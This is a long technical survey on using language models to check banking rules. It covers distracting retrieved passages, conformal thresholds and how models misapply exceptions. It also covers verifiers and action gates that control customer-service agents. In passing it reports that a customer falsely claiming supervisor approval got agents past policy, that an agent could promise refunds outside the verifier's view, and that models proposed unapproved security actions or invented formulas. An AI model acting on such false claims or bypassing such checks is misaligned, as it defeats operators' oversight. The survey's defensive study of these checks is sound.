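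Placing passages with a distracting effect above 0.8 beside the right passage reduced the accuracy of seven models by 6 to 11 percentage points. Llama-3.3-70B, the largest, fell from 81.1% to 75.2%, and Falcon-3-3B fell from 78.5% to 67.1%. Passages with an effect below 0.2 reduced accuracy by at most about 5 points. One question asked which film has the song "On the Road Again". The right passage named *Honeysuckle Rose*, and a distracting passage said that many people wrongly believed the song first appeared in *Smokey and the Bandit II*. Falcon-3-3B answered *Smokey and the Bandit II*.

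The same passages tended to distract the seven models. If a bank used a second model to confirm the first one's verdict, both might therefore make the same mistake.

Reranking made the irrelevant passages in the top five more distracting on average. An irrelevant passage must resemble a good answer to get past both the retriever and the reranker, and that resemblance can also mislead the model. Reranking also moves the right passages up, so it isn't harmful overall, but the few errors that remain are especially hard to spot.

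Training with distracting passages helped, though perhaps not in the way a bank needs. In half of the hardest training examples, no passage contained the answer, but the model still had to answer correctly. This taught it to rely on its own knowledge when the search failed. A checker should return "undecided" in that situation, so its training examples for such cases would need that as the correct output.

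### The right rule as protection

A rule can be true but not apply to the question. *MisleadQA* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether text with this flaw misleads models, using 959 multiple-choice questions about facts that depend on a date, a place or a particular person or thing. For example, a question might ask for California's minimum wage at the start of 2015, while the text correctly gives the figure for 2016. The test included only questions that a model had answered correctly without any text, so that a switch to the wrong answer could be attributed to the text.

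The true but inapplicable text made six open models switch to the wrong answer in 29.3% of cases when it appeared alone, but in only 0.9% when the right passage was there too. Text that gave the wrong figure for the right year misled the models more often, in 75.4% of cases alone and 21.0% beside the right passage.

The 0.9% and the losses of 6 to 11 points that Amiraz and colleagues measured come from tests on different texts, so they may not conflict. Wang and colleagues used short statements that explicitly stated their date or place, whereas Amiraz and colleagues selected passages because they were highly distracting. The wording of a rule may therefore matter a lot. "Users may lower their own limit" is explicit about the direction of the change, but a rule titled "Customer control of limits" could be mistaken for permission to raise one.

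For the bank, these results suggest that an irrelevant rule is most dangerous when the search has also missed the decisive one. The lowering rule might do little harm when the search also returns the administrator rule, but it might be quite misleading alone. This is a reason to accept somewhat lower precision in return for higher recall.

Judging each rule separately keeps one rule from distracting the model from another, but the model then sees every irrelevant rule without the decisive one beside it. If the search returns ten irrelevant rules and each has an independent 5% chance of producing a false verdict, at least one will do so in about 40% of checks (1 − 0.95¹⁰). The checker would need a final step that compares the verdicts and the rules behind them.

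Asking the model to remove inapplicable text first only partly solves the problem. In a separate task, the models recognized 62.4% of the inapplicable statements. If a checker removed that share of the 9.9 irrelevant rules in the earlier example and kept every applicable one, precision would rise from 21% to about 42%. When the models had correctly judged a statement inapplicable, they still chose the wrong answer it suggested for 20.3% of those questions. Telling them to use only applicable text roughly halved these errors, but mainly because they abstained more often. The instruction also lowered accuracy even when the right passage was present.

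### Newer models

Tests published in 2026 show that irrelevant text still affects many models, though to very different degrees. *Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) added distracting text to 11 sets of tasks. Text written to resemble each question without helping to answer it lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's average score from 77.8 to 48.0. This average is a harmonic mean, which gives extra weight to the lowest scores. The model's score fell from 84 to 33 on one set of questions that require several documents, but hardly changed on another set of search questions. A language model wrote the distracting text, so the text may not resemble the errors of a real search. Longer reasoning made the models less accurate when distracting text was present, so having a checker reason for longer may not help.

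*Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (Franzone, Noël and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can recognize a well-grounded answer, including when the right response is to abstain. Given retrieved text and two answers, fourteen open models chose the better answer only slightly more often than chance. Further training on such pairs improved one of the models, Ministral-8B, with the largest gains on questions that called for abstention.

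*AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that the language model it describes scored 30–40% lower on factual questions when given irrelevant documents than when given none. Training on questions with irrelevant context reduced the drop to 10%.

In contrast, *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) describes a model that abstained in all 147 trials when it was given three true but off-topic passages and told to answer only from them. It followed this instruction even when it could have answered correctly without the passages, which made it about six points less accurate with ordinary search results than with no text. This is a drawback in a question-answering service, but it would be the right behavior for a bank's checker, since a verdict has to rest on a rule.

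None of these experiments measured the strongest models of late 2026. Wang and colleagues used two of them, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, but only to help prepare and check the test. Those models may well be harder to distract, but a bank should still test its own checker. It can give the checker hypotheses that no rule covers, along with the most similar rules in the library, and count how often the checker returns "undecided".

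### Why removing some irrelevant rules may not help

Gao, Chen and Huang (2026), in *The First Drop of Ink*, varied the share of misleading passages in the distracting text, using inputs of up to about 128,000 tokens. Most of the loss of accuracy occurred while that share was still small. For one model and set of questions, 58% of the total loss occurred as the share rose from zero to 10%.

They explain this by the way a model divides its attention. If p is the share of distracting text that is similar to the question, the right passage receives approximately this share of the attention:

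attention = 1 / (1 + (1 − p)a + pb + c)

Here a and b are the amounts of attention that the distracting text would draw, relative to the right passage, if it were all unrelated or all similar, and c covers everything else in the input. In the part of Llama-3.1-8B that finds information in a text, a similar token drew about 340 times as much attention as an unrelated one. With p = 0.1, similar text therefore accounts for

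(0.1 × 340) / (0.1 × 340 + 0.9 × 1) ≈ 97%

of the attention that goes to distracting text. Adding more has little further effect, and removing some of it has little benefit. Filtering out misleading passages helped no more than filtering out random ones until almost all of the misleading passages were gone. Before that point, the improvement came from making the text shorter.

Context length doesn't explain all of the loss in accuracy. *Separating Semantic Competition from Context Length in RAG Reading* (2026) keeps the number of passages at 20 and changes how many are similar to the right one. The small model Phi-2 answered 52.5% of questions exactly when it saw only the right passage, and 24.5% when 19 similar passages were added. Replacing 15 of the 19 with less similar passages raised accuracy to 30.5%. Most of the loss remained, which fits the idea that a few similar passages cause much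 of it.

These experiments used small or older models and much longer texts than a list of 12 short rules. But if the pattern holds for rules, raising precision from 21% to 50% could bring only a small gain, because half of the list would still be similar but irrelevant rules.

### Setting a threshold

Cosine similarity scores depend on the encoder and the style of the texts, so a score of 0.7 doesn't mean that a rule has a 70% chance of applying, and a threshold that works for one library may fail for another. Scores also vary between queries. In *Principled Context Engineering for RAG*, Chakraborty, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that a fixed threshold of 0.50 kept an average of 76% of the relevant passages in one collection, with a standard deviation of 20 points across queries. A threshold of 0.60 kept only 43%.

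Conformal calibration sets the threshold from examples instead. The bank first chooses the share of applicable rules it is willing to miss, say 10%, and then proceeds as follows:

1. Experts take 99 past hypotheses and find an applicable rule for each. They read the library to do this, because a search would leave out exactly the rules it tends to miss.
2. A program computes the similarity between each hypothesis and its rule and sorts the 99 scores from lowest to highest.
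3. The threshold is the score at position 0.10 × (99 + 1) = 10, the tenth-lowest. If this calculation gives a fraction, the bank rounds it down.
4. From then on, the search returns every rule that scores at least as high as the threshold.

Suppose a new hypothesis and its applicable rule come from the same source as the 99 pairs. Their score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 positions in the combined list. The search misses the rule only if the new score is among the ten lowest, which has a probability of 10/100. This holds for any distribution of scores, even if the encoder is poor.

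The number of examples limits how low a miss rate the bank can guarantee. With 99 pairs, the limit is 1%, which the bank reaches by setting the threshold to the lowest score among them. To guarantee a lower rate, it would have to return the whole library.

The guarantee is an average, so the search can find a much smaller share of the applicable rules on some topics than on others. If 80% of hypotheses are about limits and the search finds 95% of their applicable rules, it could find only 70% of the rules for other hypotheses and still reach 90% overall. The long-run share of rules found also depends on which 99 examples the bank chose, and would typically differ from 90% by about 3 points. Because the guarantee covers one rule at a time, the search is more likely to miss at least one when three rules apply to a hypothesis.

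The method assumes exchangeability, which means that the new pair could equally well have appeared anywhere among the old ones. A bank could break this assumption by using a different language model to write its hypotheses or by adding a new area of policy. An attacker who looks for unusual gaps in the rules would break it too. After such a change the bank needs new examples, and if it switches encoders, it has to recompute all the scores. The method also requires the experts' labels to be right.

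Chakraborty and colleagues tested the method on two document collections, with separate topics for calibration and testing. It met its target at every miss rate they tried, from 5% to 40%. With a tolerated miss rate of 10%, it removed 35% of the text in one collection, and the quality score for the resulting answers rose from 0.69 to 0.70. A language model supplied the relevance labels, and people reviewed a tenth of them. The method filtered only passages that an earlier search had found, so the guarantee doesn't cover passages that search missed.

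*Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) applies the same idea to the individual claims in a finished answer, removing those that are not similar enough to the question and the retrieved text.

Conformal calibration does not control precision. It sets the threshold using only the scores of applicable rules, so its guarantee is the same however many irrelevant rules score above the threshold. If 2% of the irrelevant rules in the 500-rule library do, precision is 21%. If 20% do, the search returns about 99 irrelevant rules and precision is under 3%.

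To limit irrelevant rules, the bank also has to look at their scores. *Towards Dependable Retrieval-Augmented Generation Using Factual Confidence Prediction* (2026) partly does this. On one set of questions, it sets an initial cutoff at the 99th percentile of the scores of passages from the wrong documents. In the 500-rule library, a similar cutoff would pass only about five irrelevant rules. It would probably also reject more of the applicable ones, and the bank would have to decide which error was worse.

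Changing the threshold cannot correct the order of the results. In the three-number example, any threshold low enough to include the administrator rule also includes the lowering rule.

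## How a language model applies a retrieved rule

Suppose the search has worked, and the checker has the administrator rule together with its two exceptions, the lowering rule and the emergency rule. It still has to work out what they imply for the case. Take a new hypothesis: *Sam, who works in customer support, may raise Dana's withdrawal limit from 2,000 to 5,000 for 36 hours, because Dana is stranded abroad.*

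### Applying a rule step by step

1. Bind the general terms to the case. The actor is Sam, the limit is the one on account 4471, and the change is from 2,000 to 5,000 for 36 hours. Words such as "own" need care because they connect two terms. Sam may have an account at the bank too, but for this case the lowering rule covers only the owner of account 4471.

2. Check each condition. Raising a limit is a change, and Sam isn't an administrator. The administrator rule therefore forbids the raise unless an exception applies.

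3. Look for exceptions. The lowering rule fails because Sam doesn't own the account and the new limit is higher. The emergency rule has four conditions. Two of them hold, since Sam works in support and the limit is going up. The third is unknown, because the library doesn't define "emergency". The fourth fails, because 36 hours is more than 24. All four have to hold, so the exception doesn't apply, whatever "emergency" means.

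4. Resolve conflicts. None remains here. If the emergency rule did apply, it would permit what the administrator rule forbids, and the checker would follow the emergency rule because the library records it as an exception.

5. Conclude. The rules contradict the hypothesis.

Small changes to the case lead to different verdicts:

| Who raises the limit | Duration | Situation | Verdict on "may raise" |
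| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Support worker | 36 hours | Customer stranded abroad | Contradicted |
| Support worker | 12 hours | Customer stranded abroad | Undecided until the bank defines "emergency" |
| Support worker | 12 hours | Agreed emergency | Supported |
| Cashier | 12 hours | Agreed emergency | Contradicted |

The third step is especially easy to get wrong. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Statute to Control Flow*, use the term "silent scope omission" for applying a general rule while dropping an exception to it. The answer looks compliant and is right in most cases, so the error appears only when the exception matters. Their remedy is to write every exception into the general rule as an explicit exclusion. If L stands for all the conditions of the lowering rule and E for all those of the emergency rule, the administrator rule becomes:

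forbidden = (someone changes a limit) and (that person is not an administrator) and not L and not E

A missing "not E" is then a visible gap in the record.

Exceptions can have exceptions of their own. *RuleWeaver* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a shop that refunds items within 7 days, doesn't refund opened items, but still refunds defective ones. A customer who returns an opened, defective item on day 3 gets a refund. For a return on day 10, the wording is unclear, because "still" could override only the ban on opened items or the time limit too. Chen and colleagues' format marks such cases as ambiguous unless the text specifies which rule has priority.

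Chen and colleagues tested models such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 on 2,290 provisions from laws and company policies in Chinese and English. The models had to map the structure of each provision, not decide a case. They were better at finding the relevant clauses than at attaching them to the right part of the rule. Accuracy fell sharply when exceptions had their own exceptions, even among texts of similar length. Having a model write out the structure first helped mainly in cases that depended on an exception. In simpler cases, it could hinder the model.

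### Why a similarity score can't replace these steps

The emergency exception doesn't apply if even one of its conditions fails, however closely the rest of the case matches. Cosine similarity doesn't show whether a condition has failed, just as it doesn't show whether a withdrawal is above 10,000. The hypothesis about Sam would score high against the emergency rule whether the raise lasted 36 hours or 12.

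In *The Semantic Illusion*, Sinha (2025) measured how well similarity separates answers faithful to a source document from hallucinated ones. The main detector averaged three measures: the embedding similarity between answer and document, the judgment of a small model trained to recognize whether one text follows from another, and the share of words in the answer with no close match in the document. Sinha used conformal calibration to set a threshold that would catch about 95% of hallucinations, then counted how many faithful answers the detector wrongly flagged.

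When the hallucinations were answers swapped in from other questions, the detector flagged no faithful answers. On real model output it did much worse, flagging 50% of faithful texts in WikiBio, a set of biographies written by GPT-3, and 88% in RAGTruth, which has output from six models. On HaluEval, a set of ChatGPT hallucinations paired with correct answers, it flagged 100%. Sinha also tried other methods on HaluEval:

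| Method | Hallucinations caught | Faithful answers flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's large embedding model | 94.9% | 100% |
| Reranker | 94.9% | 99% |
| Two models trained to judge whether one text follows from another | 93.2% | 57% |
| GPT-4o-mini as judge | 67.0% | 7% |

A model judge is a language model that assesses a text, usually one written by another model. Sinha's judge received the document and the answer and had to reply with one word, "faithful" or "hallucination".

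The last row isn't directly comparable with the others, because the judge missed a third of the hallucinations. When Sinha lowered the main detector's detection target to 67% to match, it still flagged about 78% of the faithful answers. So the judge does better on HaluEval, probably because an answer with one wrong detail resembles its source about as much as a correct answer does.

Sinha never calibrated the judge to catch 95% of hallucinations, so the comparison doesn't show whether a judge could do that with few false alarms. The judge's results come from only 200 examples, all from HaluEval. The 95% confidence interval for its false-alarm rate runs from 3.4% to 13.7%, and the paper's appendix gives the rate as 11% instead of 7%. The RAGTruth figure is based on 65 faithful answers, and that test didn't include the judge. Similarity did identify the swapped answers perfectly, so a bank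 could use it to catch explanations that cite a rule on an unrelated subject.

At these rates, a judge would still leave people plenty of work. Suppose a bank's checker writes 1,000 explanations, of which 100 misstate what a rule implies. The judge would catch 67 of the 100, miss 33 and wrongly flag 63 of the 900 sound ones. An embedding detector set to catch 95 of the 100 would also flag all 900 sound ones, so someone would have to read nearly all the explanations.

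A judge's error rates also vary between tasks. In *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), people checked GPT-4o-mini's assessments of 200 short answers to factual questions, a sample that deliberately included many disputed cases. The model found 96% of the wrong answers, but only 74% of the answers it marked wrong were wrong. It did roughly the opposite in Sinha's test, where it flagged errors sparingly. *The Illusion of Progress* also found that measuring only an answer's length could score as well as elaborate hallucination detectors, so a good score on one of these tests may have little to do with truth.

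### How well models apply the rules they have

RuleWeaver resembles the bank's problem more closely. Yu, Li and colleagues took simple if-then rules from government reports, contracts, how-to guides and book summaries and had a model make them more complicated in five rounds. They built 96 scenarios that each require five of these rules. Eleven models received a scenario and a list of 200 rules, with no search to narrow the list, and had to answer a question and cite the rules they used.

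The results for four kinds of complication, averaged over all the models, were:

| Complication | What it does | Rules applied correctly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Conflict | Adds a rule with an incompatible outcome | 42.7% |
| Ironclad constraint | Adds a requirement that nothing may override | 40.6% |
| Abstraction | Replaces a specific term with a broader one | 39.7% |
| Exception | Removes a special case from the rule, such as transfers to an affiliated company | 34.6% |

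Of the six kinds tested, the models did worst on exceptions. The percentages understate how well the models apply rules, because a rule counted as correctly applied only if the model had also picked it out of the 200. Each rule also has several complications, so the differences between the rows are only a rough guide to what makes a rule hard.

About 290 of the 1,056 answers cited all five necessary rules, and these show more clearly how well the models apply rules, apart from how well they find them. In 65.6% of these answers the model still made an error with a rule it had cited, though this figure probably includes some answers that cited an unnecessary sixth rule. In 57.0% the model mishandled an exception or conflict. In another test, Yu, Li and colleagues gave three of the models only the five rules they needed. This raised the score of MiniMax-M2.7, for example, from 25.4 to 40.5 out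 of 100, so it would have missed most of the points even with a perfect search.

Long chains of reasoning were particularly hard, with the average score falling from 68.1 when the longest chain had two steps to 31.2 when it had four. The models earned 83% of the points for citing rules in the proper format and 91% of the points for avoiding outside facts, so a checker's explanation can look well sourced even when it misapplies the rules it cites.

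These scores are probably lower than current models would achieve. The models date from the first half of 2026, and Yu, Li and colleagues turned their reasoning modes off or set them to low. The scoring is also strict, since each criterion earns either all of its points or none. More reasoning may not be enough, however. In *DeonticBench* (2026), a set of 6,232 tasks on airline baggage rules and American tax, immigration and housing law, extra reasoning effort didn't consistently help, and frontier models remained weak on the hard cases.

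Yu, Cao and colleagues, whose test uses millions of arbitrary rules, also measured how well models do when given only the right ones. Qwen3-32B, DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.1 answered between 74% and 90% of these questions correctly. The rules have no exceptions and never conflict, so the models were making mistakes in fairly mechanical work. With 1,000 rules to choose from, GPT-5.5 answered 80–98% of single-rule questions correctly, depending on whether the rules were in English or logical notation. It answered only 35–47% correctly when the questions required a chain of two to four steps.

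Yu, Cao and colleagues describe three types of error:

- Omission. A big fox has 7 "ashen frosts". Entering a certain garden makes it starve, starving costs it 3 "forbidden voids", and each lost void costs it 2 frosts. The right answer is 1, but the model stopped at the first rule and answered 7.
- Incorrect use. A crocodile with 8 "crimson essences" grows 3 fins, and each fin brings 2 more essences. The model counted one fin instead of three and answered 10 instead of 14.
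- Mismatched actions. A rule says what happens when a creature "gains" a soul. The creature in the question "gets" two, and the model decided that the rule didn't apply.

A bank's checker could make all three types of error. It might stop at the administrator rule without reaching the emergency rule, count one manager's approval twice under the approvals rule, or decide that "lifting a cap" isn't a limit change. The last type is less clearly an error in a real policy. The test treats "gain" and "get" as synonyms, but a policy may define similar words differently, which would make a literal reading correct.

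### When familiar meanings override the rule

A model may also give a word its usual meaning when the rule defines it differently. Suppose the bank defines "emergency" as a system outage declared by its operations team. Being stranded abroad doesn't meet that definition, but it is an emergency in ordinary English, so a model might approve Sam's 12-hour raise even with the definition in its context.

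In *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this tendency with short programs. They gave models a full set of formal rules for a small programming language and asked for the final values of a program's variables. In one version, the rules swapped the meanings of familiar symbols, so that "+" meant subtraction and "<" meant "greater than". In another, they replaced the symbols with letters from Caucasian Albanian, an ancient script that models have rarely seen. The structure of the rules stayed the same. In a separate multiple-choice test, most models matched nearly all the rules with their English descriptions.

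| Model | Usual symbols | Swapped meanings | Unfamiliar symbols |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.3 70B, reasoning step by step | 77% | 2% | 48% |
| DeepSeek's DS-Qwen 32B | 95% | 3% | 77% |
| o3-mini | 100% | 63% | 95% |
| GPT-5-mini | 100% | 79% | 99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99% | 98% | 100% |

The first two models did far better with symbols they had hardly seen than with familiar ones that had new meanings. They could follow the supplied rules fairly well when they had no prior meaning to rely on. Step-by-step reasoning raised Llama's score from 25% to 77% with the usual symbols but lowered it from 5% to 2% with swapped ones.

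Gemini 2.5 Pro was almost unaffected, so not all models share the weakness. But Gemini did show it on much longer, machine-generated programs, where swapping meanings cut its score from 69% to 39%. Unfamiliar symbols cut it to 47%, so part of the difficulty was keeping track of any unusual rules over a long calculation.

Banks often give ordinary words narrow meanings, and these results suggest that a distinctive term such as "declared outage" would be safer than a special definition of "emergency". The comparison is imperfect, because program symbols differ from the words of a policy and a bank is unlikely to redefine "raise" as "lower". A model can also make the opposite error and obey a supplied rule that is false.

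### A second model as verifier

Another model can catch errors in application by checking each step before it takes effect. *POLICYGUARD* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) presents a verifier of this kind for AI customer-service agents. When an agent tries to change something, such as a booking, the verifier reads the company's policy, a checklist for that type of action and the whole conversation. It marks each requirement as met or not met, then passes or blocks the action. If it blocks the action, it sends the agent feedback on what is missing, for instance that the customer hasn't yet confirmed the price.

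Kang and colleagues tested the system on 50 airline tasks with simulated customers. In 24 tasks the agent should refuse a request that breaks the policy, and in 26 it should carry out a permitted change by the proper procedure. A task counted as a success only if the agent got it right in all four attempts. The agent and the verifier used the same model.

| Model | All 50 tasks, without and with verifier | 24 refusal tasks | 26 action tasks |
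| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT 5.4 | 23 → 29 | 18 → 24 | 5 → 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36 → 39 | 23 → 24 | 13 → 15 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24 → 30 | 18 → 24 | 6 → 6 |

The overall gains of 12, 6 and 12 percentage points come almost entirely from refusals, which reached 24 out of 24 with every model. The verifier hardly helped agents complete permitted changes. With GPT 5.4, 21 of the 26 action tasks still failed at least once in four attempts.

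The verifier needed to see the conversation. When Kang and colleagues hid it from a version that used the policy but no checklist, none of 104 runs of the action tasks succeeded, compared with 26% when that version could read it. By their count, 29 of the airline's 43 requirements depend on what someone said or on what the agent had looked up earlier. Checking Sam's request also requires that context, because "raise the limit on account 4471 to 5,000 for 12 hours" is the same whether or not there is an emergency.

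Kang and colleagues put this limit into a formula. Let A be the requested action, H the history before it, and p the probability that the action complies with the policy, given both. A checker that sees only A estimates this probability. Its average squared error is at least

average of p(1 − p) + average variance of p among histories that lead to the same A

The first term is the uncertainty that remains even with the full history, and the second is the error added by ignoring the history. Suppose 80% of requests identical to Sam's come during a real emergency and comply, while the other 20% don't. With the history, p is always 1 or 0 and the error can be zero. Without it, the best estimate is 0.8 every time, and the error is 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16. A better model can't reduce that error, because the history isn't in its input. For the same reason, a rival system of code checks that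 covered the requested action but not the conversation made two of the three agents less reliable overall.

When the verifier had only the checklist, without the policy text, the share of successful runs on action tasks fell from 44% to 29%, and the share of attempted changes it blocked rose from 44% to 60%. This version also had to block an action if any checklist item was unmet, so the missing text may not explain the whole difference. The full policy helps a verifier identify checklist items that don't apply to the case.

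Results outside the airline tasks were much weaker. With GPT 5.4, successful tasks rose from 68 to 69 out of 114 in a retail test and from 22 to 23 out of 114 in a telecom test, where 79 of the 88 refusal tasks still failed. The airline results also fell when the customer falsely claimed that a supervisor had approved the request. The guarded agent then succeeded on 21 of the 24 refusal tasks, compared with 18 for the agent alone. The verifier checks only actions that change something, so an agent can still promise a refund in conversation unchecked.

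A model that fills both roles may also overlook the errors its own model family tends to make, according to *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of model judges in medicine. The review also reports that judges sometimes invent flaws or change the task, and that they don't reliably apply a scoring guide as formal rules. Even so, a separate verifier did better than self-checking in the airline test. GPT 5.4 succeeded on 23 tasks without any check, 25 when it had to review its own planned actions with the same policy and checklist, and 29 with the separate verifier. Kang and colleagues didn't repeat this comparison with the other models.

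A bank that adopts this design should add a third mark, "unknown", to the checklist. PolicyGuard's strict instructions count a required step as not met if there is no record of it. That is sensible just before an irreversible action, but when checking a hypothesis it would produce a verdict from missing information. Sam's 12-hour raise would be marked forbidden only because the bank hasn't defined an emergency.

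## Turning a retrieved rule into a test that a program runs

A checker can have a model translate a rule into a test that an ordinary program runs, instead of having the model judge whether a hypothesis fits the rule. The program always returns the same result for the same inputs, and a reader can see which values it compared. The administrator rule could become a query, an assertion or a logical formula.

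A query searches records of what has already happened. This one looks through the bank's log of limit changes:

```
find changes where role(actor) ≠ administrator
  and not (actor = account_owner and new_limit < old_limit)
  and not (role(actor) = support and new_limit > old_limit
           and emergency and duration ≤ 24h)
```

Every result is a change that broke the rule. If there are no results, nobody broke the rule during the logged period, but somebody might still be able to.

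An assertion is a line in a test program that stops the test if a condition is false:

```
old = limit(4471)
request_limit(user = Dana, account = 4471, new_limit = old + 1000)
assert limit(4471) <= old
```

If the assertion fails, Dana has raised the limit, which supports the hypothesis that an ordinary user could do so. If it passes, the software may have blocked this one request, but the assertion would also pass if the server were down. The tester should therefore confirm that the same request from an administrator succeeds.

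A logical formula covers all requests: for every user, account and new limit, if the user is not an administrator and neither exception applies, the request leaves the account's limit unchanged. A prover is a program that tries to show that the formula holds for the app's code. If it doesn't hold, the prover may find a counterexample, a request for which the formula is false.

### From a library of properties to a proof

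*PropertyGPT* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2024) combines a rule search with a prover to check smart contracts. The rules in its library are formal statements called properties, for example that a token's total supply equals the sum of all balances. Experts working with the security company Certora had written 623 of them for 23 projects. PropertyGPT checks a new function in five steps.

1. Search. An encoder embeds the code that each property governs, and the program compares these embeddings with that of the new function. It returns the properties whose code scores above about 0.8, usually 10 to 20 of them.

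2. Adapt. GPT-4 receives the properties one at a time and writes a version of each for the new function.

3. Repair. A compiler checks the new property and sends any error message back to GPT-4, up to nine times. In one test, 63% of properties compiled at the first attempt and 87% after repairs. Another check catches properties that never call the function under test, because they would compile but test nothing.

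4. Rank. The program scores the properties by

   score = 0.134 × code similarity + 0.556 × similarity of code summaries + 0.141 × property similarity + 0.168 × similarity of property summaries

Each term in the score compares the new function or property with the one from the library. Liu and colleagues fitted the weights to 3,622 generated properties so that the score would predict how closely each property resembled the experts' version. Plain-language summaries of the code mattered most.

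5. Prove. The prover runs the function on symbols that stand for any value. Given a condition p before the function runs and a condition q afterwards, it tries to show that every possible starting state that meets p leads to a state that meets q. For the bank, p could be "the caller is a customer" and q "no limit is higher than before". If the proof fails, the prover searches for a counterexample to a limited depth, and a person examines what it finds.

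Liu and colleagues first held back 90 expert-written properties from nine projects and had the system generate properties for the same code. It reproduced 80% of the experts' properties (recall), and 64% of the properties it generated matched one of theirs (precision). These figures measure the finished properties, not the search results. Many of the unmatched properties were also true, so the precision figure understates how many of the generated properties were correct. In the project with the lowest precision, 11 of the 16 unmatched properties held for the contract, but the experts had not written them down.

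The system did worst on OpenZeppelin, a collection of standard contract code, where it reproduced 1 of 10 properties. Developers import this code instead of writing their own version, so the library had little similar code to search. A better model or prover would not solve this coverage problem.

With the whole library available, PropertyGPT found 26 of 37 known flaws: 9 of 13 from the public catalogue of software flaws and 17 of 24 that attackers had exploited. The best of four other tools found 5 of the 13. Liu and colleagues left some attacks out of the test, including eight price manipulations that simple properties may not catch, so 26 of 37 isn't a detection rate for attacks in general. They also ran the system on four live projects, where it reported 22 faults. Developers confirmed and fixed 12.

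Some of the 11 missed flaws were hard to express as properties. Liu and colleagues didn't know what property would describe proper randomness, for example. In another case, the contract had an access check but used it wrongly, and the generated properties didn't distinguish this from correct use. The system also missed the flaw in the lending service Euler Finance, although it generated 23 properties for that project. Similarity scores were almost no help in predicting these misses. The retrieved code scored an average of 0.68 for the flaws the system found and 0.67 for those it missed, on a different scale from the search threshold.

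The newer system LogicScan mines its library from existing contracts, so it needs no expert-written properties, but it leaves the judgment to a language model. *NOMOS* describes several other recent systems that apply formal checks to written policies. In VeriGuard, a model writes code to enforce a policy, and a verifier returns counterexamples until the code meets its formal specification. FORGE translates policies into the logic language Datalog. On six selected customer-service tasks, it raised the share of successful trials from 58% to 98%.

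### Definitions without access rules

A program can enforce only the rules it has, and precise definitions don't make up for a missing rule. *GROUND* (Pillai, 2026) tested this on an invented database for a group of car dealers. Claude Opus 4.8 turned 100 questions into database queries for users with different access rights. For instance, a manager for the western region was allowed to see only western dealers.

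| What the model had | Questions with access violations | Correct results |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Names of tables and columns | 78% | 0% |
| Retrieved descriptions of tables and columns | 53% | 0% |
| Exact definitions of business terms | 35% | 50% |
| GROUND: definitions, the user's access rule and a check of every query | 0% | 95% |

The definitions specified how to calculate service revenue, but not whose revenue the western manager was allowed to see. GROUND also gives the model that rule. Before a query runs, a program checks whether it contains the required restriction. If it doesn't, the model has to revise the query or decline to answer.

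Pillai concludes that access rules need enforcement, but the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of enforcement, because GROUND's model was also the only one given the access rule. The query needed revision for only 9 of the 82 questions that called for one, so most of the improvement probably came from telling the model the rule, with the check catching a few remaining errors. The same checks were also used for scoring, so a query that passed them could hardly count as a violation afterwards. A second test used real American vehicle-safety complaints and answers that Pillai wrote by hand. Access violations again fell, from 33% with definitions alone to zero, and correct results rose from 68% to 100%.

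The check helps most with weaker models. On a set of deliberately difficult questions, Llama 3.3 70B broke no access rules under GROUND, although only 25% of its results were correct. Even Opus 4.8 made mistakes that the program didn't check for. When it was asked for a year-over-year change, which had no approved definition, it invented a formula in all three runs.

### Gates on an agent's actions

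A gate is a program that allows or blocks each action an AI agent tries to take, such as changing a booking. *NOMOS* compiles written policies into gates. A language model reads the policy five times, proposing rules each time, and the compiler keeps the rules that appear in most of the readings. The model builds each rule by choosing a condition from a fixed list and the actions the condition should control, so it can't write arbitrary code. For example, "Basic economy flights cannot be modified" becomes a rule that blocks changes to a reservation's flights while its cabin is basic economy.

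The gate blocked most violations in simulated customer-service tasks:

| | Airline, no gate | Airline, gate | Retail, no gate | Retail, gate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Changes that broke an encoded clause | 66.3% | 2.6% | 30.8% | 6.9% |
| The same, if one "yes" can cover several announced changes | 36.8% | 2.6% | 13.6% | 5.3% |
| Tasks completed | 39.2% | 47.6% | 52.4% | 50.2% |

A separate set of hand-written rules counted the violations. The second row shows how much the results depend on the reading of the clause that requires the customer to confirm a change. The differences in completed tasks could be due to chance. The airline agent made 116 changes with the gate instead of 353, because the gate blocked so many.

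The compiler found candidate rules in only some sections of each policy. A section counts as covered even if the model encoded only one of its sentences, so the final 10 airline rules and 5 retail rules probably cover a smaller share of the text than of the sections. Of the 40 retail violations that got past the gate, 21 broke one of two clauses that had no compiled rule.

*NOMOS* also compares the gate with a model verifier based on PolicyGuard's design. Agents completed about the same share of airline tasks with either one, but the simulations took 74% longer with the model verifier.

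Whoever writes a gate also has to decide what happens when a fact is missing. A prohibition blocks an action while a condition is true, so it allows the action if the value is unknown, whereas a precondition blocks the action until the condition is true. If the role field on Dana's account is empty, "block if the role is customer" would let Dana raise the limit, but "block unless the role is administrator" would not. The second version is safer and closer to the bank's wording.

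*SOCpilot* (Barbieri, Meneses and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar check to plans that people review before anyone carries them out. Two language models drafted responses to 200 real security incidents at a financial institution, choosing from five actions such as isolating a computer or restoring it. A program then compared each of the 800 plans with the rules and removed a total of 466 actions that lacked the required approval, 431 of which were restorations.

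Putting the policy in the model's instructions was much less reliable. The share of plans that broke a rule rose from 36% to 87% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and fell from 54% to 47% for GPT-5.2. Barbieri and colleagues didn't establish why the effects differed so much.

None of the removed steps were ones that the human analysts had also taken. This is only limited reassurance, because the evidence of approval came from the same records of analysts' work that the plans were compared against. The numbers of restorations and isolations removed exactly equal the numbers that the models proposed but the analysts had not taken. An action that no analyst took may still have been a good idea, and the program has another setting that keeps such actions and marks them for approval.

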